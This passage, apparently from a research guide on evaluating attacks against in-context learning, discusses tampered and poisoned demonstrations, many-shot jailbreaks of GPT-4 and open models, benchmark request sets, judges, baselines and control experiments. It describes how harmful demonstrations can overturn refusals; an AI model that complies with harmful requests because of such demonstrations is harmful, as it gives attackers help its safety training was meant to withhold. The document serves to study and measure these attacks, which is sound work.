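For RTE this gives $k = 0.24$. Out of 100 queries, the model answers 24 reliably and gets another 38 right by chance, so most of the right answers that the attack overturns were lucky guesses. On SST-2 the same calculation gives 84 reliable answers and 8 lucky ones. Real models' answers do not split so neatly into these two groups, but the two datasets would still differ in this way under a more realistic account.

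Chen and colleagues found that predictions that changed more often under harmless edits to the prompt were less likely to be correct, with a correlation as strong as −0.40 on average. They note that this does not establish a cause. Still, if rewording an instruction can change an answer, an attacker searching for damaging edits should find them easily.

The barer SST-2 prompt is an even starker case. GPT2-XL's clean accuracy with eight shots was 49.8 per cent, no better than chance, yet the ASR was 96 per cent. Because the model had no measurable ability at the task to begin with, this ASR does not measure its robustness.

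The RTE figure shows that the attacker could steer the answer on every query, since an attack that merely confused the model would have left about half its answers right, and this one left none. It does not establish that the model had a reliable skill for the attack to destroy. To test that, an evaluator needs a task with clean accuracy well above the stricter chance baseline. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep only the queries that the model answers correctly with several different sets of clean demonstrations, which removes many of the lucky answers. Those queries will be easier than average, and the evaluator should say how many remain.

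### More shots and more room to tamper

In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the attack success rate (ASR) rises from one shot to four, and again from four to eight. Wang and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations make in-context learning less robust. Zhou and colleagues also report more success with eight shots than with two or four.

Part of the rise in ASR comes from changes in clean accuracy. LLaMA-7B's accuracy on SST-2 under attack was 40.0 per cent with one shot and 40.2 per cent with eight. Its ASR rose from 42 to 56 per cent only because clean accuracy had improved, so an operator who expected an attack would have lost nothing by using more shots. On DBpedia, Vicuna-7B's clean accuracy fell from 77 to 41 per cent as the number of shots rose, so the model was doing poorly even without an attack.

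A more serious problem is that adding demonstrations gives the attacker more text to change. The similarity limit applies to each demonstration separately, so an attacker with eight demonstrations can change roughly eight times as much text as an attacker with one. The search for damaging edits also continues until it succeeds or runs out of words, so a longer prompt allows more attempts. We therefore cannot tell from the results whether the extra demonstrations weakened the model or only gave the attacker more text to change and more attempts.

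To separate the two, an evaluator has to vary the number of shots and the amount of tampering independently. A minimal design has four conditions:

| Condition | Shots | Altered demonstrations | Words altered in each | Total words altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 4 | 32 |

Comparing A with D, as Wang and colleagues in effect do, changes both the number of shots and the amount of tampering. Comparing A with B isolates the effect of extra shots, and comparing B with D isolates the effect of extra tampering. Comparing B with C shows whether it matters if the attacker spreads the changes out. The search should have the same number of attempts in every condition, and the altered demonstrations should appear in random positions because order can affect the answer. Scoring only the queries that the clean model gets right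 with both one shot and eight would prevent changes in clean accuracy from distorting the comparison.

*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* comes close to comparing B with D. The attacker alters part of the pool from which the system draws five demonstrations. In tests with Llama2-7B on SST-2, accuracy fell by more than 7 per cent when a tenth of the pool was altered and by 15 per cent when a fifth was. When the whole pool was altered, accuracy fell from 89 per cent to between 18 and 27 per cent, depending on the kind of change. The shot count was the same throughout, so altering more of the pool lowers accuracy even when the number of demonstrations is fixed.

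Theoretical work also treats the two quantities separately, though in much simpler models that fit straight-line relationships. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) use separate symbols for the numbers of clean and tampered examples. For models trained against such attacks, they prove an error bound that rises with the square root of the number of tampered examples in the test.

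*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) finds that altering one example can force a chosen answer from a single-layer model, in which case extra room would hardly matter. Fu and colleagues caution that an earlier result of this sort let the attacker change the example without limit, which is unrealistic for text.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) suggests that extra examples can help the defender. In its synthetic tests, the number of additional examples needed to keep the error constant grew with the square of the attack's strength, and larger models needed fewer. This result may not carry over to language models, but if it did, condition B would be more robust than condition A, the reverse of what the advICL table appears to show. That possibility is a good reason to run the comparison.

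### Tampering for one query or for all of them

In the main advICL results, the attacker prepares a fresh set of tampered demonstrations for each query. To do this, the attacker must know the query and its right answer, and be able to change the demonstrations before the model sees them. Someone who publishes a prompt or poisons a store of demonstrations usually has to prepare one set and leave it in place for every query users send.

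Wang and colleagues tested this second situation on LLaMA-7B. They first took demonstrations tuned to one query and put them in front of others. They then built a transferable version of the attack, which tunes a set on 15 queries and applies it to new ones. They scored both with the relative drop in average accuracy, the third formula applied to all classes together. The results with eight shots were:

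| Dataset | Tuned to each query | Tuned to one query, used on others | Tuned on 15 queries, used on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 98% | 33% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 56% | 24% | 41% |
| TREC | 91% | 9% | 50% |
| RTE | 100% | −2% | 10% |

The 72 per cent success rate on DBpedia, where accuracy fell from 79 to 22 per cent, is the study's strongest evidence of a practical threat. RTE had the highest rate, 100 per cent, when the tampering was tuned to a single query, but the lowest when it had to work across queries. Tampering tuned to one RTE query slightly improved accuracy on the others, and even the transferable version reduced accuracy by only a tenth. This fits the suspicion that the 100 per cent came largely from answers that were easy to flip one at a time.

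With the transferable version, the success rate still rises with more shots on SST-2 and TREC, but it stays roughly level on DBpedia (73, 77 and 72 per cent) and falls on RTE (20, 14 and 10 per cent). The claim that more demonstrations reduce robustness therefore holds consistently only when the attacker can tune the tampering to each query.

The attacker in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* knows even less. They do not see the test queries, the number of shots or the prompt layout, and may have to prepare the changes on a model other than the target. With changes prepared on Llama2-7B and every example in the pool tampered with, replacing words with synonyms reduced GPT-4's accuracy on SST-2 from 95 to 82 per cent. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the set-up is useful to copy because it denies the attacker information that a real outsider would not have.

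An evaluator who claims that tampering is reusable must keep the tuning queries out of the test set and report how many tuning queries were used. Wang and colleagues found that tuning on more queries made the attack stronger and more consistent, so a failure with 15 queries does not rule out success with 100.

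## Setting up a jailbreak test

To test whether demonstrations can jailbreak a model, an evaluator has to choose the requests, the source of the demonstrations, a baseline, a definition of success and a judge. A request set has no answer key, so the definition and the judge can affect the result as much as the attack does.

### The request set

A safety-trained model should refuse every request in the set but be capable of answering it, because otherwise a failure to help isn't evidence of refusal. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found many requests in older sets that break one of these rules. One set includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model has presumably never seen. Another includes a request about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discusses. Mazeika and colleagues also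 tried to exclude requests with common innocent purposes, such as writing encryption functions, because developers would not want a model to refuse them.

Older sets also contain many similar requests. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520, so a model that complied only with those would still show an attack success rate of almost 5 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues found only 58 distinct behaviours in the set. Error margins that treat the 520 requests as independent will therefore be too narrow.

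Many researchers now use a subset of 50 AdvBench requests. According to *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), it is the most common benchmark in earlier work on attacks that need no access to a model's internals. The subset has less repetition, but it is small. With $n$ independent requests, the 90 per cent margin of error on a success rate is at most

$$1.64\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

This gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way for 50 requests, and about 5 for the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues built.

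StrongREJECT covers six categories of harm. It uses questions with checkable answers that a person with internet access could write up within an hour. It excludes any request that at least one of nine well-known models answered without an attack. Only 25 AdvBench requests met these criteria.

HarmBench is broader, but attack success rates differ across its parts. Mazeika and colleagues found higher rates on requests that come with a passage of context than on standard ones. Rates on copyright requests were low, partly because an attack counts only if the model reproduces the protected text. Evaluators should name the parts of HarmBench they use and report results for each separately. The parts also differ in how much a successful attacker would gain. One of the researchers, with ten minutes and a search engine, could find answers to half of 20 sampled AdvBench requests but to none of 20 HarmBench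 requests with context.

### Separate pools for demonstrations and tests

Harmful demonstrations are easiest to find in the request set used for the test. Wei and colleagues, who introduced the In-Context Attack in 2023, drew 20 requests at random from AdvBench and took the harmful answers from Vicuna-7B, which they had jailbroken by another method. They then tested the attack on AdvBench.

Each demonstration includes an answer, so if a test request also appears among the demonstrations, the model can copy the answer from the prompt. The attacker gains nothing from this, having already had the answer. Wei and colleagues specify that the demonstrations should use requests other than the target, which would rule out exact copies. They do not mention removing near-duplicates, and AdvBench contains many. For example, 24 of its requests are about bombs, and a random draw of 20 requests has about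 a 62 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

If the 520 requests were divided evenly among 58 behaviours, about nine to each, then after a draw of 20 demonstrations, about 27 per cent of the remaining requests would share a behaviour with at least one of them. The real share is higher because the requests are divided unevenly. Nobody knows how much this overlap raised the published success rates, since a model may not copy a demonstration even when it could. But a high success rate on such a test cannot show that unrelated demonstrations weaken refusals in general.

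Taking the test requests from a second dataset does not guarantee separation, because Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's standard behaviours partly on AdvBench. Searching for identical wording can also miss overlap. *HARC* (2026), a study of a defence, reports that one of the training sets it used shared topics with its attack tests but no exact prompts.

It is safer to group the requests by behaviour and then assign whole groups to either the demonstration pool or the test pool. Tuning the attack requires a third pool. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, split their requests into development, checking and test sets for part of their study. Another option is to filter the demonstrations for each query, as in *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), which discards candidates that are too similar to the target request.

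As in a classification test, the evaluator should draw several sets of demonstrations. Wei and colleagues repeated their procedure three times and reported the average. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), which does not study attacks, uses ten sets of demonstrations at each shot count, keeps them the same for all queries and reports the spread.

The tester also has to choose a format for the demonstrations. For *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, the researchers checked by hand that every question opened in the same way and every answer had the same layout. This makes it less likely that inconsistent formatting explains the result, but a uniform pattern may be easier for a model to follow, so the result may not hold for a more varied set.

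### The baseline rate

The baseline rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers with no attack. It can be high. Zephyr 7B is an open-weight model whose developers tuned it to be helpful but did not train it to avoid harmful outputs. When Mazeika and colleagues sent it HarmBench's 200 standard requests unchanged, it complied with 83 per cent. An attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 70 per cent, which would look like a powerful jailbreak if the baseline had not been measured.

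The baseline, or success rate with no attack, depends on the whole set-up, so it is better to measure it in a new run than to take a figure from another paper. Wei and colleagues recorded a baseline of 1 per cent for Vicuna-7B on AdvBench. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 AdvBench requests to Vicuna-7B and got 4, 24 or 30 per cent, depending on the judge. The baseline run should use the same requests, model settings, number of attempts and judge as the attack run. The UK AI Security Institute's version of *StrongREJECT* makes a baseline run easy because it adds no jailbreak unless the evaluator selects one.

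Suppose a model answers 30 per cent of requests at baseline and 65 per cent under attack. The attack has added 35 points, but it could only overturn refusals, and there were only 70 of those in every 100 requests. If $b$ is the baseline rate and $a$ the rate under attack, the share of refusals overturned is

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b} = \frac{0.65-0.30}{1-0.30} = 0.50$$

This formula assumes that the attack never turns an answer into a refusal, which can happen, as the Zephyr result shows. Comparing the model's replies to each request with and without the attack is better. Chowdhury and colleagues keep only requests that the model refuses when they are unaltered, just as a classification test can keep only queries that the classifier got right before the attack. In both cases, the evaluator should report how many items the filter removed.

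### Success criteria from loose to strict

There are four common standards for deciding whether a reply counts.

| Criterion | The reply counts if | Usual judge | What can wrongly count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | It contains none of a list of phrases such as "I cannot" | A text search | Nonsense, harmless text and answers to a different question |
| Attempt at the behaviour | The model did what the request asked, or clearly tried to | A trained classifier | Answers that are wrong or useless |
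| Graded rubric | It scores high enough for being specific and convincing | A language model with scoring instructions | Detailed, confident falsehoods |
| Correct, complete and usable | Its content is true and sufficient to help the attacker | A language model with web search | Instructions that are accurate but too vague to follow |

The refusal-phrase test takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it can miss successful attacks and count failed ones as successes. The list that Wei and colleagues used includes the words "illegal" and "never", so a full set of harmful instructions with a legal warning at the end would count as a refusal. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the token limit on replies altered success rates by up to 30 per cent under this kind of judge. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens for HarmBench.

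For most requests, HarmBench judges replies with a classifier trained to recognise the requested behaviour. A reply counts if the model does what the user asked, even if it adds warnings. Replies that merely discuss the request, or that are vague or very short, do not count. On a sample labelled by people, the classifier matched the human labels 93 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a test that looks for refusal phrases. Mazeika and colleagues also ran both on harmless paragraphs about unrelated subjects. The classifier correctly rejected 98 per cent of them, and the refusal-phrase test only 28 per cent.

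HarmBench's classifier counts an attack as successful if the model attempts the harmful task, even if the content is wrong. For example, an attack succeeds if the model agrees to write malicious software but produces code that does not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to separate a model's safety measures from its abilities, since the model in this example failed to write working malware because it programs poorly, not because it refused.

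### The StrongREJECT score

A graded rubric gives partial credit. In the StrongREJECT rubric, a language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. Let $r$ be 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ and $c$ be the ratings for specificity and convincingness, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z = (1-r)\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

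The two ratings add up to between 2 and 10, so subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. A refusal always scores 0 because $1-r$ is then 0.

Suppose a model does not refuse and gives a fairly detailed but only moderately convincing answer. The judge assigns $s=4$ and $c=3$, so

$$z = (1-0)\frac{4+3-2}{8} = \frac{5}{8} = 0.625$$

An average score and a success rate are not interchangeable, even when they come from the same rubric. Souly and colleagues report the average score, while Nguyen and colleagues count a reply as successful if it scores above 0.5. Ten replies that each score 0.625 would have an average of 0.625 but a success rate of 100 per cent. Five perfect answers and five refusals would have an average of 0.5 and a success rate of 50 per cent.

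Souly and colleagues compared their rubric with people's ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rubric's scores were on average only 0.01 higher than people's, while the refusal-phrase test's scores were 0.48 higher. The rubric rates how convincing a reply is, but a convincing reply may still be incorrect. The StrongREJECT software documentation describes a variant that also rates accuracy, but the evaluator has to supply a correct answer to the harmful request.

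### Checking whether the answer is correct

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, try to check correctness without an answer key. They count a jailbreak only if the reply is relevant to the harmful request, factually correct, and complete enough to be useful, with any steps in a workable order. Their system, SEAV, splits the reply into steps and searches the web for evidence about each one. It then works out which steps depend on others and checks their order. A language model uses these results to score the reply from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.25 counts as a success.

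A test of SEAV used 154 replies from models that had chosen to give a wrong answer instead of refusing. The replies looked like successful jailbreaks but were supposed to be useless. Five existing types of judge accepted between 57 and 96 per cent of them as successful jailbreaks, with the StrongREJECT rubric accepting the most. SEAV accepted 42 per cent. Nobody checked each reply for errors, and a model that tries to be wrong may occasionally be right, so the true error rates could be somewhat lower. Even so, 42 per cent is high for a system designed to catch such replies.

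A judge could do well on that test by rejecting almost everything. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues also ran SEAV on 262 replies that people had labelled as jailbroken or not. It found 97 per cent of the jailbreaks, and 86 per cent of the replies it accepted were jailbreaks according to the human labels. This is about as good as the StrongREJECT rubric.

A separate test used 137 ordinary how-to guides. When the steps of a guide that a judge had accepted were rearranged so that the procedure no longer worked, SEAV rejected the guide in 61 per cent of cases and the StrongREJECT rubric in fewer than 2 per cent.

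They then re-examined replies that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. SEAV rejected 51 per cent of the sampled successes in one benchmark, 35 per cent in a second, 22 per cent in a third and none in the fourth. The samples were small, from 49 to 77 replies, and contained only multi-step answers. These figures measure disagreement with the original labels, and no independent panel decided which judgements were correct.

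SEAV is also expensive. Checking 1,000 replies costs about $200 and takes nine hours if the checks run one after another. SEAV is weakest at checking whether replies are complete. In a spot check of the how-to guides, Wu and colleagues found that instructions such as "tighten until secure" could pass even though they left out details the reader needs.

Wu and colleagues do not want SEAV to replace measures of refusal. A model should refuse some requests regardless of what it knows, including requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. If it tries to help and gets the chemistry wrong, SEAV counts the jailbreak as failed, even though the safety training has also failed. For such requests, Wu and colleagues suggest counting any reply other than a refusal as a failure of the model.

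HarmBench's attempt standard suits the claim that demonstrations can overcome safety training, because it counts an attempt at the harmful task as a success even if the model does it badly. To claim that an attacker would get real help, an evaluator needs to check that the replies are correct. An evaluator with the budget can score the same saved replies by both standards and report both results without running the attack twice.

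### Checking the judge

A judge that worked well in one study may do badly on another model or attack. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) compared two judges with hand labels for 500 replies from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Of the replies that HarmBench's classifier flagged as jailbreaks, 79 per cent were harmful, compared with only 14 per cent for the other judge. But of the harmful replies that at least one of the two judges flagged, HarmBench's classifier caught only 30 per cent, while the other judge caught 85 per cent. A hand check should therefore include replies that the judge did not flag as well as those it did.

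Human labellers should use the same definition of success as the judge. Using more than two categories also helps. Chowdhury and colleagues separate refusals, harmful compliance and everything else, so an incoherent reply doesn't have to count as either a safe reply or a successful jailbreak.

If an attack uses one judge to choose among its attempts, a different judge should assign the final score, because the attack may learn to exploit the first judge's mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues supply one classifier for developing attacks and another for the final test.

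### The In-Context Attack results

Wei and colleagues' study shows how these choices combine. They tested three open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, all of which are now far behind the frontier. The attacker needed no access to the models' internals. The table lists success rates as percentages, with AdvBench first and HarmBench second. Gaps mark prompts that were too long for the smaller models' context windows (the amount of text they can read at once) or that the researchers did not run.

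| Demonstrations | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / 19 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 11 |
| 1 | 8 / 24 | 0 / 19 | 1 / 10 | 0 / 11 |
| 5 | 45 / 59 | 12 / 38 | 43 / 43 | 1 / 12 |
| 10 | 87 / 60 | 58 / 50 | 50 / 46 | 46 / 32 |
| 15 | 89 / 62 | – | 55 / 53 | 79 / 55 |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81 / 65 |

Five demonstrations barely affected GPT-4, but with 20 it complied with 81 per cent of AdvBench requests and 65 per cent of HarmBench requests. This was strong evidence at the time that a user could overcome a leading model's safety training with demonstrations alone.

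The gap between 81 and 65 per cent is harder to interpret. Differences in the baseline do not explain it, because GPT-4 complied more often with HarmBench requests than with AdvBench requests before the attack. Adjusting for the baseline with the formula above widens the gap, since the attack overturned 81 per cent of refusals on AdvBench and about 61 per cent on HarmBench.

At least three other differences could have contributed. HarmBench includes types of request that AdvBench lacks. The demonstrations came from AdvBench, so they probably resembled its test requests more closely. Wei and colleagues also judged the responses differently. For AdvBench, they combined a check for refusal phrases with HarmBench's classifier and had people settle conflicts between the two. For HarmBench, they used only its official automated judgement. The same uncertainty applies to Vicuna's baselines of 1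 and 19 per cent. To separate the causes, an evaluator would have to score both sets with the same judge and use demonstrations from neither.

Nguyen and colleagues later ran a version of the attack with 20 demonstrations on 50 AdvBench requests and got much lower rates. With a StrongREJECT-style judge, the attack scored 44 per cent on Vicuna-7B, compared with a baseline of 24 per cent. It scored 0 per cent on Llama 2-7B and 2 per cent on Qwen3-8B. Nguyen and colleagues were not trying to reproduce the original scores, and their settings differed in many ways.

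The context window may be an especially important setting. Nguyen and colleagues gave Vicuna and Llama 2 a window of 2,048 tokens. In a window twice that size, Wei and colleagues could fit at most 15 demonstrations for Vicuna and 10 for Llama 2. Some of the 20 demonstrations may therefore never have reached the models. Evaluators should check the length of the full prompt before concluding that a model resisted the attack.

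### What a jailbreak rate measures

A jailbreak rate depends on at least four things: the strength of the model's refusal training, its tendency to follow the pattern in the prompt, its ability to answer the request, and the judge's standard for counting a response as a jailbreak. For example, if a new model had the same refusal training as its predecessor but followed patterns better, its rate would rise.

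How much the model's ability affects the measured success rate depends on the judge's standard. Let $q$ be the share of requests that the model does not refuse, and $u$ the share of those replies that contain a correct and usable answer. With perfect judges, the loosest standard, which counts every reply that isn't a refusal, gives a success rate of $q$. The strictest, which counts only replies with a correct and usable answer, gives $qu$.

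| Model | Not refused ($q$) | Usable if not refused ($u$) | Loosest standard | Strictest standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The strictest standard makes the two models look equally safe, even though A refuses much less often and would be the more dangerous of the two if its general abilities were better. The loosest standard shows the difference in refusals but doubles A's apparent usefulness to an attacker. Reporting $q$ and $u$ separately avoids both problems.

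Even $q$ reflects both refusal training and how strongly the model follows the demonstrations. The baseline shows how often the model refuses without demonstrations, but not why adding them changes its behaviour. Providers of commercial models may also filter requests or replies outside the model. Mazeika and colleagues could not turn off such filters for Claude or Gemini, so they could not directly measure how well the models themselves resisted attacks. The evaluator should count blocked requests separately where the provider reports them, and otherwise describe the result as a test of the whole service.

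## Checking that the effect comes from the demonstrations

A high attack success rate does not by itself show that an attack has affected in-context learning. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), Llama-2-7B labelled 96 per cent of a set of SST-2 sentences correctly with no demonstrations. It had learned to judge film reviews in training, so it had almost nothing to learn from demonstrations. If an attacker tampers with the demonstrations and the model's answers change, the attacker has not removed a skill that the model learned from them.

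Jailbreak tests have a similar problem. A prompt with 20 harmful demonstrations is far longer than a bare request and may contain many phrases in which an assistant agrees to help. The attacker may also have reworded the request. Any of these differences could make the model less likely to refuse, even if it learned nothing from the demonstrations. The evaluator has to run control conditions to tell these explanations apart.

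### Whether correct labels matter

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how much a model relies on the labels in its demonstrations. As Dai and Patel summarise the dispute, Min and colleagues argued that correct labels often matter less than the set of possible labels, the kind of text and the layout of the prompt. If so, demonstrations can help even when some of their labels are wrong. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo and colleagues found that correct labels can matter a great deal, depending on model size and prompt design.

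A robust result may only mean that the model ignores the labels in its demonstrations. Such a model will keep its accuracy when an attacker corrupts the labels, but an attack on the texts might still succeed. The kind of corruption also matters, because on a two-label task, swapping every label gives the model consistent examples of the opposite rule, whereas random labels give it no consistent rule.

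In Yu and colleagues' tests, swapping the labels pushed LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on SST-2 far below chance, so the labels clearly influenced the model. This result is compatible with the view that a few wrong labels do little harm. An evaluator can determine whether the labels affect a given model's accuracy on a given dataset by running the same demonstrations with correct, random and swapped labels.

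### Tasks that a model cannot do without demonstrations

Prior knowledge is easier to rule out with a task that the model fails until it sees examples. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) uses two such tasks. One hides an arithmetic operator. From examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14", the model has to work out that the question mark means addition and apply it to new numbers. The other task maps invented words to real colours and objects. The table gives accuracy in per cent with clean demonstrations.

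| Model | Hidden operator, 0 shots | Hidden operator, 4 shots | Invented words, 0 shots | Invented words, 4 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35 | 84 | 3 | 95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 99 | 3 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 | 83 | 7 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 90 | 8 | 93 |

Guessing among the three operators would score 33 per cent, so the models could do little on either task without examples.

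Jiao and colleagues then corrupted one demonstration at a time. In the operator task, for instance, one sum might use subtraction while the rest used addition. They paired each corrupted prompt with a clean one that differed only in that demonstration, so nothing else in the prompt can explain a difference in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. It still fell with eight demonstrations, seven of them correct.

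The errors also suggest that the effect comes from the corrupted example. When Qwen3-4B went from a right answer to a wrong one on the operator task, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule 81 per cent of the time, and for Llama-3.2-3B it did so 71 per cent of the time. There are only two wrong operators, so a model that picked one of them at random would match the corrupted rule about half the time, and only the excess over 50 per cent counts as evidence.

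Further evidence comes from switching off parts of the models. Jiao and colleagues identified attention heads that reacted strongly to the corrupted example. These heads are components that carry information from one part of a prompt to another. Switching off between five and ten of them improved accuracy on corrupted prompts by up to 11 per cent in relative terms, whereas switching off random heads reduced it. The gain varied, and in Qwen3-4B it stayed below 2 per cent.

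These drops are not attack success rates, since nobody searched for the most damaging example and the corruption was an openly wrong answer. The tasks are also artificial and are most useful alongside an ordinary test. If an attack flips sentiment labels but has no effect on a task that depends entirely on its demonstrations, it probably doesn't work by disrupting what the model learns from them.

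### Correct demonstrations that hurt

Qiu and colleagues found that demonstrations can hurt performance even when every label is correct. They edited SST-2 sentences to reverse their sentiment, usually by adding a negation, and updated the labels to match. For example, "I can say … that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say …", and its label changed from positive to negative. Every prompt contained 32 demonstrations and stated that the task was sentiment analysis.

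The control experiment replaced demonstration sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." The table gives percentage accuracy on unedited test sentences, averaged over 100 random runs. In the last two columns, all 32 demonstrations have changed.

| Model | No demonstrations | Clean | Edited, labels correct | Neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
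| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.0 | 96.8 | 92.1 | 94.9 |

The column without demonstrations makes it possible to split the damage in two. Let $z$ be accuracy with no demonstrations, $c$ accuracy with clean ones and $t$ accuracy with altered ones. Then

$$c - t = (c - z) + (z - t)$$

The first bracket is the benefit of having demonstrations, which the alteration can at most cancel. The second is any further harm, which leaves the model doing worse than it would with no examples. For Llama-2-7B, the loss of 43.1 points divides into 3.6 points of lost benefit and 39.5 points of further harm, so the edited examples misled the model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that when most examples contain a reversal, a model may start to apply one to plain sentences too.

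The neutral facts are unrelated to film reviews but reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy by only 14 points, so disruption alone doesn't explain the larger loss. Qwen2.5-3B was an exception. When only a quarter of its demonstrations changed, neutral facts reduced its accuracy to 92.0 per cent, while the correct but edited sentences reduced it only to 96.5 per cent. The same control may therefore give opposite results on different models.

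The damage also depended on how many examples were edited. Llama-2-7B still scored 95 per cent with half of them edited. The largest recent models that Qiu and colleagues tested, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, lost less than one point even with all 32 edited.

Similar edits had smaller effects on logic problems, where distracting facts in the demonstrations lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the hard set from 57.8 to 51.9 per cent. On the same set, Gemma-4-31B scored 85.9 per cent with clean demonstrations and 87.3 per cent with none, so clean demonstrations may not help.

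Wang and colleagues' attack also edits the demonstration texts and leaves the labels alone. Part of its effect might come from making the demonstrations unlike the queries, which simple edits can do without any search. An attack should therefore have to beat both the clean prompt and simple edits of the same size.

### Controls for a classification test

| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
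| No demonstrations | The model already knew the task |
| Clean demonstrations, reordered or drawn again | The answers were unstable before any attack |
| Random alterations of equal size | Any disturbance would have done the same damage |
| The attacker's added text, placed outside the demonstrations | The text works wherever it appears |

All four should use the same queries, label words and number of shots as the attack.

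In the run without demonstrations, a model that can classify the text may still fail because the prompt doesn't specify which words count as answers. Qiu and colleagues avoided this by stating the task in the prompt and allowing the model to output only valid labels.

Redrawing the clean demonstrations gives a floor for the attack success rate, because some right answers turn wrong whenever the prompt changes. Suppose, as before, that a model with accuracy $a$ knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest among $K$ labels. If new demonstrations make it guess afresh, the expected success rate with no attacker is

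$$\frac{a-k}{a}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The fraction $(a-k)/a$ is the share of correct answers that were lucky guesses, and the term in brackets is the chance that a new guess is wrong. For LLaMA-7B with eight shots, the formula gives 31 per cent on RTE and 4 per cent on SST-2. The true floor is probably lower because a real model will repeat many of its guesses. The evaluator should measure it by redrawing or reordering the examples several times.

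Accuracy also depends on the position of the edited demonstrations. Qiu and colleagues edited 28 of the 32 demonstrations and varied which ones. Llama-2-7B's accuracy was lowest (58 per cent) when the edited demonstrations came last, and was 70 per cent when they came first. For Llama-3.1-8B the reverse was true: accuracy was 93 per cent when they came last and 85 per cent when they came first. The control should therefore alter demonstrations in the same positions as the attack.

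Random alterations should change the same number of words or tokens as the attack and obey the same similarity limit. As with shot count, the comparison would be unfair if the attacker could alter the text more. The control also needs the same number of tries. If the attack tests 200 edits on a query and keeps the most damaging, the control should test 200 random edits and keep the most damaging. Otherwise, the attack may do more damage only because it had more tries.

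The last control matters most for attacks that add tokens, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues. The evaluator can put the same tokens after the instruction and leave the demonstrations clean. If the success rate stays the same, the effect comes from the tokens themselves and doesn't depend on placing them in the demonstrations.

### Mixing harmful and harmless demonstrations

In a jailbreak test, the baseline rate cannot show which part of the prompt weakened the refusal. Dai and Patel's mixed prompts help to separate the parts. Let $N_h$ be the number of harmful demonstrations, $N_b$ the number of benign ones, in which the assistant answers an ordinary request, and $P$ the chance that the model complies with a new harmful request. Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses:

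- Under the total-count hypothesis, $P = f(N_b + N_h)$. The model learns that the assistant always complies, so both kinds of example have the same effect.
- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, $P = f(N_h)$. The model already answers ordinary requests, so seeing more of them tells it nothing new.
- Under the joint-count hypothesis, $P = f(N_b, N_h)$. Both numbers matter, and benign examples may either raise compliance (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

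The demonstrations and the test requests came from separate datasets. A classifier labeled the refusals, and every other reply counted as compliance.

To test the total-count hypothesis, they fixed the total number of demonstrations and varied the harmful share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 25 points. They also cut every demonstration to at most 2,000 characters. These controls make prompt length an unlikely explanation for a rise in compliance. A chi-squared test, which checks whether several rates differ by more than chance would produce, showed clear differences in compliance across the harmful shares for Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B at every total from 4 to 128.

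Topic could also have explained the difference, because ordinary conversation is about different things from harmful requests. Dai and Patel repeated the test with safe requests that sound dangerous, then with harmless rewrites of the harmful requests that kept their sentence structure. The trends held in those three models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the difference disappeared at all six totals when the benign examples were rewrites. The case against the total-count hypothesis is therefore weaker for that model, though neither kind of demonstration had much effect on it.

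The harmful-count hypothesis needed a different test. Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32, added benign ones, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard way to model a yes-or-no outcome:

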